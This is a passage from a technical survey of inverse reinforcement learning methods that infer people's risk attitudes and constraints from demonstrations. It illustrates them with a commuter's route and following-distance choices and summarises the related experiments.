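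The envelope also covers people who don't know the probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg described the best-known case in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn, whether the \$10 prize is for a red ball or a black one. No single guess about the second urn justifies both choices, but an envelope does. Someone who allows for anything from 40 to 60 red balls in the second urn faces a worst expected prize of \$4 for either colour, against \$5 from the first urn. Decision theorists call this preference ambiguity aversion, to distinguish it from aversion to risks with known probabilities.

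### Cutting away distributions

The basic algorithm deals with a single decision whose costs the learner knows. It needs actions that can vary continuously, so the choice between bridge and detour is a poor example. Suppose that on the detour the driver follows a lorry that sometimes brakes hard, and she leaves a gap of $u$ car lengths. Her cost is $u^2$ if the lorry drives on and $(10-u)^2$ if it brakes. The learner sees her leave 3 car lengths, which gives a cost of 9 if the lorry drives on and 49 if it brakes.

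1. Start with every possible distribution, which here means every braking probability $q$ from 0 to 1. A driver with this envelope considers only the worst case and would leave 5 car lengths.
2. Find the distributions that would make the observed choice optimal. Under such a distribution, a slightly larger or smaller gap cannot lower the expected cost, so its derivative, $2u(1-q) - 2(10-u)q$, must be zero. At $u = 3$ this gives $q = 0.3$.
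3. Among these distributions, find the highest expected cost of the observed choice. Here there is only one candidate, with a cost of $0.7 \times 9 + 0.3 \times 49 = 21$.
4. Discard every distribution under which the observed choice would cost more than that, which here means every $q$ above 0.3. If 0.4 belonged to her envelope, for example, she would value the gap of 3 at 25 or more and would have dropped further back.
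5. Repeat with the next observed choice, cutting into whatever is left.

The condition in step 2 comes from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend the zero-derivative rule for finding a minimum to problems with limits on the variables. If the driver is pressing the accelerator to the floor, for instance, the learner can conclude only that she would not gain by easing off.

With more outcomes, let $g(x,u)$ be the list of costs of action $u$ in state $x$, one for each outcome. For an observed pair $(x^*, u^*)$ away from the limits of the controls, steps 2 and 3 amount to

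$$\tau' = \max_{v}\; g(x^*,u^*)^\top v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla_u\, g(x^*,u^*)^\top v = 0$$

where $v$ ranges over probability distributions. Both lines are linear in $v$, so this is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Step 4 keeps the distributions with $g(x^*,u^*)^\top v \le \tau'$. They lie on one side of a flat boundary, a region called a halfspace, so Singh and colleagues call the procedure sequential halfspace pruning. With three outcomes, the possible distributions form a triangle, and each choice slices a piece off it with a straight line.

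If the driver is perfectly consistent, the cuts never remove any part of her true envelope. Let $\tau^*$ be the highest expected cost of her action under any distribution in that envelope. Because the action is optimal, some distribution in the envelope satisfies the condition in step 2 and has an expected cost of exactly $\tau^*$. The learner maximises expected cost over all distributions that satisfy the condition, including this one, so $\tau'$ is at least $\tau^*$. Every distribution in her envelope has an expected cost of at most $\tau^*$, so the cut keeps them all.

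### What the cuts leave behind

The learner infers an outer approximation, a set that contains the true envelope and may be larger. A larger envelope means a higher worst case, so a learner with little data overstates the driver's risk aversion, and one with no data assumes she considers only the worst case. Majumdar and colleagues intended this conservatism. It is sensible for a robot that will copy the driver, since the robot will err towards caution, but a robot that has to predict her behaviour may predict that she will leave more room than she does.

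By the same logic, if the driver crosses the bridge, the learner can rule out every accident probability above 0.1, since under any of these crossing would be worse than the 10-minute detour. If she takes the detour, the learner can conclude that her envelope contains some probability of at least 0.1, but this rules nothing out. A learner that works only by cutting therefore learns only from the risks the driver accepts. After a month of detours, it would still model her as the worst-case driver it assumed at the start.

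Mistakes are a more serious problem, because the learner never restores a distribution it has discarded. If the driver follows the lorry at 1 car length on one careless morning, the learner discards every braking probability above 0.1, however many later mornings the driver stays 3 car lengths back. The learner can also overestimate risk aversion. Majumdar and colleagues point out that if a demonstrator changes from risk-averse to risk-neutral halfway through, the method will still conclude that the person is risk-averse.

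Singh and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data from a consistent demonstrator, the learner's envelope predicts the same action as the true one in every state of a closed, bounded and convex region. The demonstrations must come arbitrarily close to every state in that region. The costs must vary continuously with the state and be strictly convex in the action, meaning that the cost curve bends upwards everywhere, as $u^2$ does. They must also grow without limit for extreme actions, which is a milder condition. Whether anything similar holds for non-convex costs was an open question when Singh and colleagues wrote.

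This theorem is about predictions in the region the learner has seen, and the learned envelope may still be too large. In the lorry example, the learner keeps every braking probability from 0 to 0.3. The driver's true envelope might run only from 0.1 to 0.3, but the lower end makes no difference to a driver for whom braking is the bad outcome. The lower end would matter if she were waiting to overtake and wanted the lorry to slow down.

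In a simulated test with three outcomes, ten state variables and five controls, the learner's prediction error fell sharply after 10 demonstrations, and its envelope came close to the true one after about 20.

The algorithm does not use the true probability of braking. If the lorry brakes on 10% of mornings, a risk-neutral driver who knows this leaves a gap of 1. A gap of 3 could come from a driver with CVaR at $\alpha = 1/3$, who knows the true figure and triples it, or from a risk-neutral driver who wrongly thinks that the lorry brakes on 30% of mornings. The method returns the same envelope for both, but only the second driver would shorten the gap to 1 on learning the true figure.

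### When the learner doesn't know the costs

Usually the learner doesn't know exactly what the driver cares about. In that case, both papers write the cost as a weighted sum of features, such as time lost and damage, with unknown weights $c(h)$. Coherent risk measures are positively homogeneous, so multiplying all costs by the same positive number doesn't change which action has the lowest risk. The learner can therefore assume that the weights add up to 1.

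The expected cost now contains products of two unknowns, the probability $v(j)$ of outcome $j$ and the weight $c(h)$ of feature $h$, so the problem is no longer linear in the unknowns. Majumdar and colleagues treat each product as a single unknown, $z_{jh} = v(j)\,c(h)$. The problem is linear in these products, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so the learner can cut away halfspaces as before and predict new choices directly from the region that remains.

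Singh and colleagues add a way to separate the two factors afterwards. Suppose the driver gives time a weight of 0.8 and damage a weight of 0.2, and acts on a braking probability of 0.3. The products are then

| | Time | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry drives on | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.7 |
| Lorry brakes | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

Because the probabilities and the weights each add up to 1, the row totals are the probabilities and the column totals are the weights. The learner computes these totals for every corner of the set it has kept. The corners together give an estimate of the envelope, and each corner also gives an estimate of the weights.

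However, the linear program also admits tables that are not products. Entries of 0.60 and 0.10 in the top row and 0.20 and 0.10 in the bottom row have the same totals, but they describe a driver who cares more about damage, relative to time, when the lorry brakes. Ruling out such tables would make the problem non-convex and hard to solve. Singh and colleagues instead suggest checking that the estimates of the weights cluster tightly and that each table is close to a product. In a simulation with three features and 200 demonstrations, the estimated weights clustered near the true ones.

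The learner cannot make this separation for the bridge. The harm of an accident counts only if one happens, so the entry for "accident harm when nothing goes wrong" never affects a choice, and the learner cannot complete the totals. It can infer only the product of the accident's weight and its probability, which is the ambiguity between $L$ and $\alpha$ from the previous section in another form. Following a lorry is more informative because the gap counts against the driver whatever the lorry does.

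### Preparing and reacting

Driving is a sequence of decisions, and the learner sees only one of the ways events could have unfolded. If the lorry brakes, the learner sees how the driver responds, but not what she would have done if the lorry had sped up, even though her earlier position depended on her plans for both.

Majumdar and colleagues handle this with a "prepare-react" model, in which random events happen at regular intervals. Shortly before each event, the driver prepares by moving to a position from which she can cope with any outcome. Afterwards she reacts, knowing what has happened. In the original version, she looks ahead only to the next random event.

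Splitting behaviour this way helps separate costs from risk attitude. Nothing is random during the reaction, so risk attitude does not affect it. The learner can therefore infer the cost weights from the reactions by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. It then uses these weights to calculate how the driver would have reacted to the events that did not occur. That gives the full list of costs she faced while preparing, and the learner can solve a linear program and cut the envelope as before. The separation assumes that she has the same costs in both phases and reacts optimally.

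Singh and colleagues let the driver look ahead to several random events. They calculate her risk step by step, working backwards from the last event, which is the time-consistent method that Majumdar and Pavone recommend. With several events, the reactions that the learner cannot see include plans for later events, and the exact cuts lead to a non-convex problem that cannot be solved in reasonable time.

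They therefore give up the cuts and fix the directions of the envelope's sides in advance, leaving the learner to find how far in each side should move. In their driving study the sides were simply an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each event. They also replace the perfectly consistent driver with a noisily optimal one, who chooses a short stretch of driving $\hat{u}$ with probability

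$$P(\hat{u}) \propto e^{-\beta\,\tilde{\tau}(\hat{u})}$$

where $\tilde{\tau}(\hat{u})$ is the risk of the stretch, including what may follow. The learner adjusts the limits and the cost weights together to make the observed driving as probable as possible. The exponent contains the risk of a plan before anyone knows how it turns out, so this formula does not describe a driver who can choose to be lucky.

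One careless moment in a demonstration now slightly lowers the probability of the data instead of permanently removing part of the envelope. However, the fitted envelope is no longer guaranteed to contain the true one, so the method may overestimate or underestimate risk aversion when data are scarce. The convergence theorem also no longer applies.

### Ten people behind an erratic car

Majumdar and colleagues first tried the method on ten people with a joystick. Each had to follow a simulated car as closely as possible without passing it. Every two seconds, the simulation set the leading car to one of five speed settings, and a bar on the screen counted down to the next change. Each time, the car had a 0.025 probability of slowing down sharply, so this happened less than once a minute on average.

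Some participants dropped well back just before each change and closed up afterwards, while others stayed close throughout. For one of the most cautious, the fitted envelope lay almost entirely among distributions with a high probability of slowing. With one minute of training data per person, the risk-sensitive model predicted the following distance better than a risk-neutral one for eight of the ten participants, with errors up to about 30% smaller. For one participant, however, its average error was 11.6, against 5.6 for the risk-neutral model. The envelope is an outer approximation, and this person's covered nearly all possible distributions because the data had ruled out very few. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that without the countdown, cautious people might have kept a large constant distance.

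Singh and colleagues used a commercial driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car did nothing, accelerated or slowed down (probability 0.3 each), or changed lanes (probability 0.1). The ten participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After about a minute of practice, each participant drove for one minute to provide training data and another minute to test the predictions.

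The comparison model was also noisily optimal, looked two manoeuvres ahead and could fit its own cost weights, but it minimised the expected cost under the true probabilities. The table gives the percentage by which the risk-sensitive model reduced the average prediction error on the test drive.

| Participant | Distance behind the leader | Forward speed relative to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.0 | 23.1 |
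| 9 | 18.6 | 17.1 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 10.4 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 12.7 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | −0.3 |

The average improvement in distance is about 11%, and most of it comes from a few people. Participant 2 stayed about six car lengths (25 metres) behind the leader and often slowed down in advance. The fitted envelope put the leader's probability of slowing down between 0.5 and 0.85, although the true probability was 0.3. The gain was largest when the danger was greatest. At one point the cars were less than four lengths apart, and the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted braking with a probability of about 0.89, while the risk-neutral model predicted manoeuvres that would have brought the cars closer together. The risk-neutral model did better in a few segments, mainly when the cars were five or six lengths apart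 and little was at stake. Singh and colleagues attribute this to slight overfitting and too little training data.

Participant 5 also braked in advance but had a very different envelope, which gave slowing down a very low probability and allowed a wide range of probabilities for acceleration. Singh and colleagues describe this person as ambiguity-averse. Participant 4 followed at about three car lengths and had an envelope with no clear bias. The two models performed about equally well for this person, as expected if the person was risk-neutral, because the risk-sensitive model includes risk neutrality as a special case.

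Singh and colleagues argue from these results that changing the cost weights is not enough to explain cautious driving. The risk-neutral model could put a heavy weight on getting too close, yet it still predicted worse, which is evidence against one simple version of the penalty explanation. But Singh and colleagues had chosen the shape of the penalty curve in advance and the weight could only scale it, so a penalty that rose more steeply at short distances might have predicted better.

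I find it harder to say how much of the improvement is due to risk aversion.

The comparison model used the true probabilities of the four manoeuvres, which participants had not been told. The risk-sensitive model would therefore also fit better for a risk-neutral person who had misjudged how often the leader slowed down. Participant 2's envelope suggests such a misjudgement because it excludes the true probability. For example, a cost of 10 that arises whenever the leader does anything except slow down has a true average of 7, but its worst-case average under this envelope is at most 5. A purely risk-averse person would never value a cost below its true average, so the fitted envelope must also reflect some mistaken belief. The study also did not include a rival model with a fixed following distance.

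### Prospect theory

Other researchers have fitted attitudes to danger with quite different assumptions. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, start from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point $y_0$. The value of an outcome $y$ is

$$v(y) = \begin{cases} k_+\,(y-y_0)^{\zeta_+} & \text{if } y > y_0 \\ -k_-\,(y_0-y)^{\zeta_-} & \text{if } y \le y_0 \end{cases}$$

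If $k_-$ is larger than $k_+$, losses weigh more than equal gains. The exponents set the attitude to risk. In experiments with one-off decisions they usually lie between 0 and 1, which means people are risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses. A coherent risk measure whose envelope contains the true probabilities cannot represent this risk-seeking, since it never values a gamble above its average.

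Ratliff and Mazumdar apply the curve to surprises, meaning the difference between how well an action turns out and the value $Q$ that the agent had assigned to it. With a reference point of zero, $Q$ settles where the average of $v$ over all surprises is zero. Suppose the driver has $k_+ = 1$, $k_- = 3$ and both exponents equal to 1. An uneventful crossing is a pleasant surprise of $-Q$, and an accident an unpleasant one of $-100 - Q$, which counts three times. Solving

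$$0.95\,(-Q) + 0.05 \times 3 \times (-100 - Q) = 0$$

gives $Q \approx -13.6$, so she takes the 10-minute detour. With $k_- = 2$ the value would be about $-9.5$ and she would cross.

To fit the curve, the learner assumes the demonstrator is noisily optimal, calculates how $Q$ changes with each parameter, and adjusts the parameters step by step to make the observed choices more probable. It must know the rewards and choose the type of curve in advance. Singh and colleagues object that the right type is hard to know beforehand, and that the learner must re-solve the demonstrator's whole decision problem at every step.

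In one experiment, Ratliff and Mazumdar simulated an agent with a prospect-theory curve in a small grid, recorded 10,000 trajectories and fitted the wrong type of curve to them, an exponential, which cannot bend one way for gains and the other way for losses. The true and fitted action probabilities differed by an average total variation distance of 0.054, compared with 0.015 for the right type of curve. The wrong curve still reproduced the agent's most likely path, so checking only that path would not have revealed the mistake. Their other test used real prices and travel times from ride-sharing in Washington, D.C., but the passengers were simulated, so neither test shows how well the model fits people.

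*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers a risk measure from choices that are not always consistent with it. It searches a broad class that includes many of the usual risk measures, and argues that coherent measures and trade-offs between mean and variance cover only part of the risk preferences people show in practice.

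### Random rewards

Wu and colleagues' distributional inverse reinforcement learning treats the reward for an action as random and infers its whole distribution. Because one cannot infer how much a reward varies by matching average returns, they compare whole distributions of returns by first-order stochastic dominance. One return dominates another if, at every threshold, it is no more likely than the other to fall below that threshold. The learner looks for reward distributions under which the demonstrator's return comes as close as possible to dominating the return of the learner's own policy.

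In a test on a five-by-five grid, one goal gave a reliable reward and the other a variable one. A simulated risk-averse agent chose the reliable goal in nine of ten runs. From these runs, the method recovered both goals and the variability of the second, while a Bayesian method that matches only averages missed the variability. The method was also applied to 159 sequences of behaviour from mice exploring an arena, and the average rewards it inferred had a correlation of about 0.3 with dopamine levels measured in the animals' brains. In another test, it learned from ten demonstrations by a simulated running robot that risked a random penalty at high speed. The learned policy scored 3,469, compared with 3,540 for the demonstrator and 2,828 for a policy that copied the demonstrator's actions.

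But Wu and colleagues fix the risk attitude in advance rather than inferring it. They use CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ in most experiments and leave learning the attitude from demonstrations to future work. They report that results are not very sensitive to the choice as long as it is not too far from the demonstrator's real attitude. In the bridge example, however, the choice matters a great deal. A learner that assumes $\alpha = 0.05$ treats crossing as a certain accident, so it can infer from the detour only that an accident is worse than losing 10 minutes. A learner that assumes risk neutrality would infer that an accident is worse than losing 200 minutes.

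### Risk fields from videos

In *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025) infer risk from the distances people keep between objects. For example, a person carrying a cup of water keeps it farther from a laptop than from an empty cereal box. They trained a model on seven videos of someone moving objects around a table, each 30 seconds to two minutes long, to predict how often a careful person brings one object within a distance $d$ of another. The general knowledge came from a language model, which rated about 60,000 pairs of everyday objects from unsafe to safe.

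They combine the two by Bayes' rule into a score they call viability:

$$\text{viability}(d) = P(\text{distance} < d \mid \text{safe}) \times P(\text{safe})$$

Both terms depend on the pair of objects. If 30% of the distances in safe demonstrations were below 20 centimetres, and the pair had a 0.5 chance of being safe in general, the viability at 20 centimetres would be 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Low viability means high risk. In practice, the second term is also softened as the distance grows.

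Bayes' rule would also require dividing by how often the objects come within that distance overall, safely or not. Calculating this would take unsafe examples, such as film of a knife passing close to a person, and the method's main attraction is that it doesn't need them. Chen and colleagues drop the term by assuming that, before one considers the task or safety, distances do not depend on what the objects are. They justify this by arguing that a robot can move an object anywhere in its workspace. As a result, the learner treats a large distance as evidence of caution even if the layout of the table caused it.

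The scores agreed well with people's judgements. Seventeen people ranked videos of a cup approaching various objects in two scenes. In both, the model picked the same safest and riskiest videos as they did. In 16 experiments with a robot arm, 14 people rated how risky its movements looked. Movements planned with the risk field received the best rating 134 times out of 224, against 62 for movements steered by a person and 13 or 14 for each of two learned robot policies.

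However, "risk" here is not a risk attitude. The model contains no random outcomes and no penalties, and Chen and colleagues say that the absolute value of a score has no physical meaning. The scores can rank a cup near a laptop as riskier than a cup near a book, but they don't measure how much extra time a person would spend to avoid either. To plan the robot's movements, Chen and colleagues convert the graded score into a fixed boundary by finding the distance at which viability reaches 0.1 and keeping the robot outside that radius. The person in the videos may have been weighing the chance of a spill against the effort of a longer path, but the planner treats the space around the laptop as forbidden.

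## Fitting a deterministic prohibition

A learner that fits a prohibition starts from what the driver never does. The bridge is quicker than the detour by the learner's figures, but she never crosses it, so perhaps something forbids it. Zhang and colleagues state this inference as a lemma. If a demonstrator earns as much reward as her constraints allow, any alternative that earns more must break a constraint somewhere, because otherwise she would have taken it. The alternative's reward has to include what happens afterwards, since a shortcut can lead into a traffic jam.

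The lemma requires the learner to know the reward exactly and the demonstrator to make no mistakes. Most of the methods below allow for some mistakes but still require exact knowledge of the reward.

### Removing routes to raise the likelihood

Scobee and Sastry assume a noisily optimal demonstrator in a deterministic environment. Let $C$ be a set of forbidden states and actions. A trajectory that touches $C$ has a probability of zero, and any other trajectory $\xi$ has probability

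$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\xi' \text{ avoiding } C} e^{R(\xi')}$$

where the reward again absorbs $\beta$. The normalising constant $Z(C)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the learner sees $N$ independent trips $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_N$ and all of them avoid $C$, their joint probability is

$$P(\xi_1, \dots, \xi_N \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{R(\xi_i)}$$

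The reward is known, so the product on the right is the same for every candidate. Only $Z(C)$ varies, and it shrinks with each trajectory that $C$ removes. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any trip the driver made.

Suppose the driver has three routes to the office. The method assumes deterministic outcomes, so the learner treats the bridge's accident risk as a certain loss of 5 minutes, the average loss. The detour loses her 10 minutes, and a winding route through back lanes loses her 17.5. With $\beta = 0.4$ per minute, the three weights are $e^{-2}$, $e^{-4}$ and $e^{-7}$. She takes the detour on all ten mornings.

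| Forbidden | Bridge | Detour | Lanes | Probability of ten detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% | 1 in 1.8 billion |
| Lanes | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0 | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| Bridge | 0 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 62% |
| Bridge and lanes | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Forbidding the bridge makes the ten trips about a billion times more probable, while forbidding the lanes changes almost nothing because she would rarely have used them anyway. Forbidding both still fits best, so the method needs a way to reject prohibitions that barely improve the fit.

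### Adding one constraint at a time

Finding the best combination of constraints is a maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard. Scobee and Sastry therefore build the set greedily from small constraints, each of which forbids a single state, action or feature (such as "toll road"). Each round adds the constraint that removes the most remaining probability without excluding any demonstration. After two rounds, the chosen constraints remove at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair. The guarantee weakens with more rounds but never falls below about 63%.

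The algorithm stops when another constraint would barely improve the fit. It measures the fit by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predicted frequencies of trajectories match the observed ones and grows as they differ more. The formulas above imply that a constraint removing a fraction $r$ of the current probability lowers the divergence by $-\ln(1-r)$. Scobee and Sastry use a threshold of 0.1, so a new constraint has to remove more than about 9.5%. Once the bridge is off limits, forbidding the lanes would remove 4.7% and lower the divergence by 0.049, so the algorithm stops after forbidding only the bridge.

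They chose this measure because, unlike the likelihood, it doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. But the rule therefore ignores the amount of evidence. After a single trip by the detour, the algorithm forbids the bridge, although an unconstrained driver takes the detour about one morning in eight. It still permits the lanes after a thousand such trips, although a driver free to use them would have done so about 47 times. More data helps only when a new trip uses something the learner would otherwise have forbidden.

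In a test on a nine-by-nine grid, simulated agents took short paths from one corner to another under hidden constraints. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that agents heading for the bottom right corner would rarely make. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the fit was excellent but many inferred constraints were false.

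Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle and divided the floor into one-foot squares. The algorithm detected the obstacle but forbade only some of its squares, along with three squares outside it.

### A classifier instead of a list

A list of candidate states is impractical for a robot whose position and joint angles vary continuously. Anwar and colleagues instead use a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$ that scores each state-action pair between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). A trajectory's score, the product of its step scores, replaces the yes-or-no test in the likelihood.

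Training alternates between two stages. First, a program learns to earn as much reward as it can under the current scores. Then the network raises the scores of steps in the expert's trajectories and lowers the scores of steps in the program's. The two changes tend to cancel where both go, so scores fall mainly where only the program goes, and it has to look for reward elsewhere in the next round.

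A flexible network could still forbid everything the expert didn't do. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues add a sparsity term, $-\delta \sum_\tau |1 - \zeta(\tau)|$, to the objective that the network maximises, where $\delta$ is a fixed weight, not a tolerance. The term is zero when every trajectory scores 1 and becomes more negative as scores fall, so a prohibition improves the objective only if the gain in likelihood outweighs the penalty.

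The network's scores never reach exactly 1, so every trajectory carries some small cost and no policy could meet a budget of zero. Anwar and colleagues therefore use a very small positive budget. Although the method is meant to infer a prohibition, training imposes a strict limit on average cost.

In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for moving away from its starting point, and a hidden rule forbade positions more than 3 units behind that point. Anwar and colleagues' method matched the expert's performance, as did a rival method that added the logarithm of the score to the reward. They then transferred the learned constraints to a simpler robot and to one with two disabled legs, and only their own method's constraints allowed expert-level performance. Robots trained with the rival method's constraints never broke the rule but earned less than robots trained without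 any constraint, which suggests that those constraints forbade too much.

Later results are less favourable. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on five simulated robots, using demonstrations that always obeyed the true constraint. The trained programs broke that constraint in 0% of test runs with one robot, 40% with another and 88% with a third.

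Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, criticise multiplying the scores of a trajectory's steps. One unfamiliar step can give the whole trajectory a low score, and so can many slightly doubtful ones, since fifty steps that each score 0.95 have a product of only 0.08. Their method instead values each step separately, giving the task reward in states that resemble the demonstrations and a penalty elsewhere, so that the program can learn to return to safety after straying. They do not try to recover the constraint itself, so although the program may behave safely, it does not show whether the demonstrator was obeying a prohibition.

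### Cheaper routes not taken

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) use logic instead of the probabilities that Scobee and Sastry use. They generate trajectories that have the same start and goal as a demonstration, obey the known physical limits and do better on the demonstrator's objective. If the demonstration was optimal, each of these trajectories must be unsafe somewhere.

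To find trajectories with a lower objective value than a demonstration, the method treats each trajectory as a point in a high-dimensional space. Starting from a point in the region of such trajectories, it repeatedly moves a random distance in a random direction without leaving the region. It then divides the world into cells and looks for a labelling in which every cell on a demonstration is safe and every trajectory with a lower objective value contains at least one unsafe cell. A cell is certainly unsafe if no labelling that marks it safe meets both conditions.

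A long trajectory that outperforms the demonstration reveals little, because any of its cells could be the unsafe one. The method therefore also varies short stretches of a demonstration and keeps the rest fixed. If changing only one point produces a trajectory that outperforms the demonstration, the new point must be unsafe.

Chou and colleagues show the gain on a five-by-five grid with a hidden U-shaped obstacle. Before any demonstrations, there are $2^{25}$ possible unsafe sets, or about 34 million.

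| Demonstrations | Sets consistent with the safe paths | Sets also consistent with the cheaper paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

No further demonstration could distinguish the last three, because no higher-reward path passes through only one of the two cells still in doubt. A learner that returned only the most likely constraint would not show this ambiguity.

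They also prove that only the outer layer of an unsafe region, one step deep, can be identified with certainty. If the police close a district, an observer can learn from the driver's detours that its outer streets are closed, but can't be certain about the inner streets, because every route to them passes through an outer one.

Real drivers are not optimal and may have overlooked a lower-cost path. In an experiment where people steered a simulated car around an obstacle, Chou and colleagues treated paths with less than 90% of the demonstrated cost as certainly unsafe. For paths between 90% and 100%, the assumed probability of being unsafe fell steadily from 1 to 0. The error was higher than in any of their other experiments.

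*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaces the grid with shapes such as boxes, which lets the learner draw conclusions about places that no trajectory has visited. For a robot arm with seven joints, seven optimal demonstrations were enough to recover limits on the position and angle of its hand almost exactly, provided the learner knew that the limits formed a box.

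### Learning without unsafe data

To learn where the expert refuses to go, the classifier methods have to send the program there, which is safe in a simulator but can be dangerous on a real road. Some later methods learn from a fixed set of recordings, but they still need examples from policies that may break the rules.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) infer the constraint from safe demonstrations alone. Their method first uses the demonstrations to learn a model of how the system moves. It then takes 24-step stretches, alters the expert's actions at random and uses the model to predict the results, so no robot has to carry out the altered actions. If an altered stretch would have earned more reward than the original, including the estimated reward after the stretch ends, the method treats it as a violation.

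A second kind of evidence comes from applying the KKT conditions to the demonstrations themselves. If the expert could get more reward by going slightly further in some direction but doesn't, a boundary probably lies there.

Both kinds are necessary. The learned constraint rejected every movement in the test data when training used only the imagined violations, because they gave no information about what was safe. When training used only the KKT conditions, the constraint was too permissive in four of five simulated robot tasks.

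In four mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden areas (their intersection divided by their union) averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for an earlier method that used both safe and unsafe data. In the five robot tasks, policies trained with the new constraints spent 35% to 97% fewer steps in violation. Zhang and colleagues inferred the constraints without unsafe data, but they trained these policies on the unsafe recordings after filtering them through the learned constraint. In every task, at least 92% of the imagined violations broke one of the true rules.

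This makes learning a constraint much less dangerous, but it still uses the same inference that Chou and colleagues made in 2018. The accuracy of that inference is limited by how well the learner knows what the demonstrator wanted.

### Missing aversions and accidental violations

Suppose the driver in the three-route example has no prohibition and minimises CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$, so she counts the crossing as 25 minutes instead of 5. If she is noisily optimal with the same $\beta$, she takes the detour ten times in a row with a probability of 60%, compared with 62% for a driver who is forbidden to use the bridge. The algorithm cannot infer her risk aversion because it fixes the crossing at 5 minutes and can only add prohibitions. It therefore forbids the bridge, although she would usually cross it if the detour and the lanes each took 40 minutes.

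The same happens with any other error in the reward. Anwar and colleagues built a small track on which an agent earns reward for driving onto certain tiles. The expert drives around the track as intended, but an agent trained on this reward steps back and forth on one tile. Their method learns a constraint that prevents this. Nothing on the track is dangerous, so the constraint, though useful, is a correction to a badly written reward.

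Zhang and colleagues tested how much their method depends on the exact reward by replacing it with a network trained to predict it. Violations rose in all five tasks, in one case from 15 to 89 per thousand steps, partly because a network can predict rewards accurately and still be wrong about which small changes would increase them.

Scobee and Sastry's experiment with the volunteers suggests a partial remedy. They learned the reward from people crossing the same floor before the obstacle was there, so the reward already included any existing preference for certain paths. A learner could likewise learn the reward from the driver's trips before the bridge became dangerous. It would then not mistake an old habit for a prohibition, but it would still mistake a new aversion for one.

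Randomness causes the opposite error, in which the learner rejects a real prohibition. Suppose the driver never chooses to enter the bus lane, but one icy morning her car slides into it. Every constraint that forbids the bus lane now gives that trip a probability of zero, so the learner rejects it, however well it fits the other 999 trips. Chou and colleagues' basic method makes the same error because it marks every cell that a demonstration passes through as safe.

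Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method requires demonstrations without violations. For random environments, they suggest assuming that someone has already removed the failures, and rescaling the probabilities of what remains. On the bridge, this would hide the danger. Forbidding accidents would lower the predicted share of crossings only from 87.6% to 87.0%, because the 95% of crossings that end well would remain in the data. To explain a driver who never crosses, the learner would have to infer that the bridge itself is forbidden.

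A classifier is less brittle, since one bad step lowers the likelihood without making it zero. When Liu, Luo and colleagues added random actions to the expert's behaviour, Anwar and colleagues' method was more robust than its rivals, but its performance dropped sharply once 80% of the demonstrations contained violations. But a classifier cannot represent how often the driver accepts a violation. To keep the bus-lane rule after the slide, a learner has to give violations some small probability, which turns the prohibition into a chance constraint.

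## Fitting a chance constraint and its tolerance

On the icy morning when the driver slid into the bus lane, driving beside the lane may have carried a 2% chance of entering it, while the chance would have been close to 100% if the driver had steered towards it. A limit of 2% permits the ordinary driving but rules out the deliberate turn. McPherson and colleagues fit limits of this kind by extending Scobee and Sastry's search for the most likely prohibition to environments where actions have random outcomes, and by inferring a tolerance along with each constraint.

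### A limit for each dangerous state

With $\psi(s')$ for the tolerance of a dangerous state $s'$, their per-step limit permits action $a$ in state $s$ only if

$$P(s' \mid s,a) \le \psi(s') \quad \text{for every dangerous } s'$$

The limit applies to how probable a bad outcome is when the driver chooses, so a permitted action can still end badly. Fitting the limit therefore requires the transition probabilities and the assumption that the driver knows them.

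Among the permitted actions, the demonstrator is noisily optimal. The learner calculates her behaviour backwards from the end of the trip, with a soft Bellman recursion:

$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V_{t+1}(s')], \qquad V_t(s) = \log \sum_{a \text{ permitted}} e^{Q_t(s,a)}$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, with $\beta$ absorbed as before. An ordinary Bellman recursion sets the value $V$ of a state to the $Q$ of its best action. The soft version sets $V$ to the logarithm of the sum of $e^Q$ over the permitted actions, which is close to the best $Q$ when one action has a much higher $Q$ than the rest. A permitted action has probability $e^{Q-V}$, and any other action has probability zero. Because $Q$ averages over what may happen next, the model does not assume that the driver can choose which outcome follows an action.

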